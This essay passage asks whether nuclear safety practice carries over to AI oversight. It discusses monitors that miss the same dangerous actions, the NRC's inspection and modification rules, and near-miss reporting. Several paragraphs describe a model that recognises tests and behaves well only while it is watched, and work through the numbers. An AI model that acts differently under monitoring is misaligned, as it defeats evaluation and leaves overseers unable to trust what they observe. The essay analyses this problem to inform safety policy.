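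A second, independent monitor with the same error rates would help greatly. About ten harmless actions a day would set off both monitors, along with nine of the ten dangerous ones. But if both monitors used the same underlying model and shared a tenth of their false alarms, about 1,000 harmless actions a day would still set off both. The monitors could also miss the same dangerous actions, and reviewers might take the lack of an alarm from either one as strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

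### Whether the analogy holds

Critics cited in Hatz's review object that AI is general-purpose software, that it develops much faster than nuclear power did, and that people disagree about its risks.

Engineers can calculate when water in a reactor will boil, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Reactors also run for decades, so operators can apply the lessons from an incident at one reactor to others for years. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safety of existing reactors to systems that took decades and much trial and error to develop. If AI companies replace a model every six months and investigators need a year to study an incident, their findings will describe a model that is no longer the latest.

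Unlike a valve, a model can also behave differently when it is being monitored. Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, it would fail about once on average instead of ten times, with a 37% chance of no failures.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that nuclear engineers understood their reactors less well than the first objection implies. The people who trained Three Mile Island's operators did not know how the reactor would behave with a leak at the top of the pressuriser. Near-miss reporting and outside inspection are useful because designers overlook things, so they may be more valuable for AI than for reactors.

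Operators of American nuclear power stations can make many modifications without permission, but they must assess each one and get the NRC's approval first if it would raise the risk more than minimally. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest certifying an AI company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. Someone must still recognise which changes matter, which is hard because a small change in training can affect a model in ways its developers do not expect.

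Nuclear inspectors have also dealt with people who react to being watched. Employees at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant concealed information from the NRC. The NRC has long kept inspectors permanently at power stations, and it compares what companies say with their records. AI companies could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. But this comparison could also fail if a model behaves well whenever it detects possible monitoring, and nuclear safety practice offers no tested remedy for that.

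Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson. For example, an AI company that set a target of one catastrophe in 10,000 years could not show that it had met the target. It could still start recording near misses now, without waiting for a theory of how its models work.
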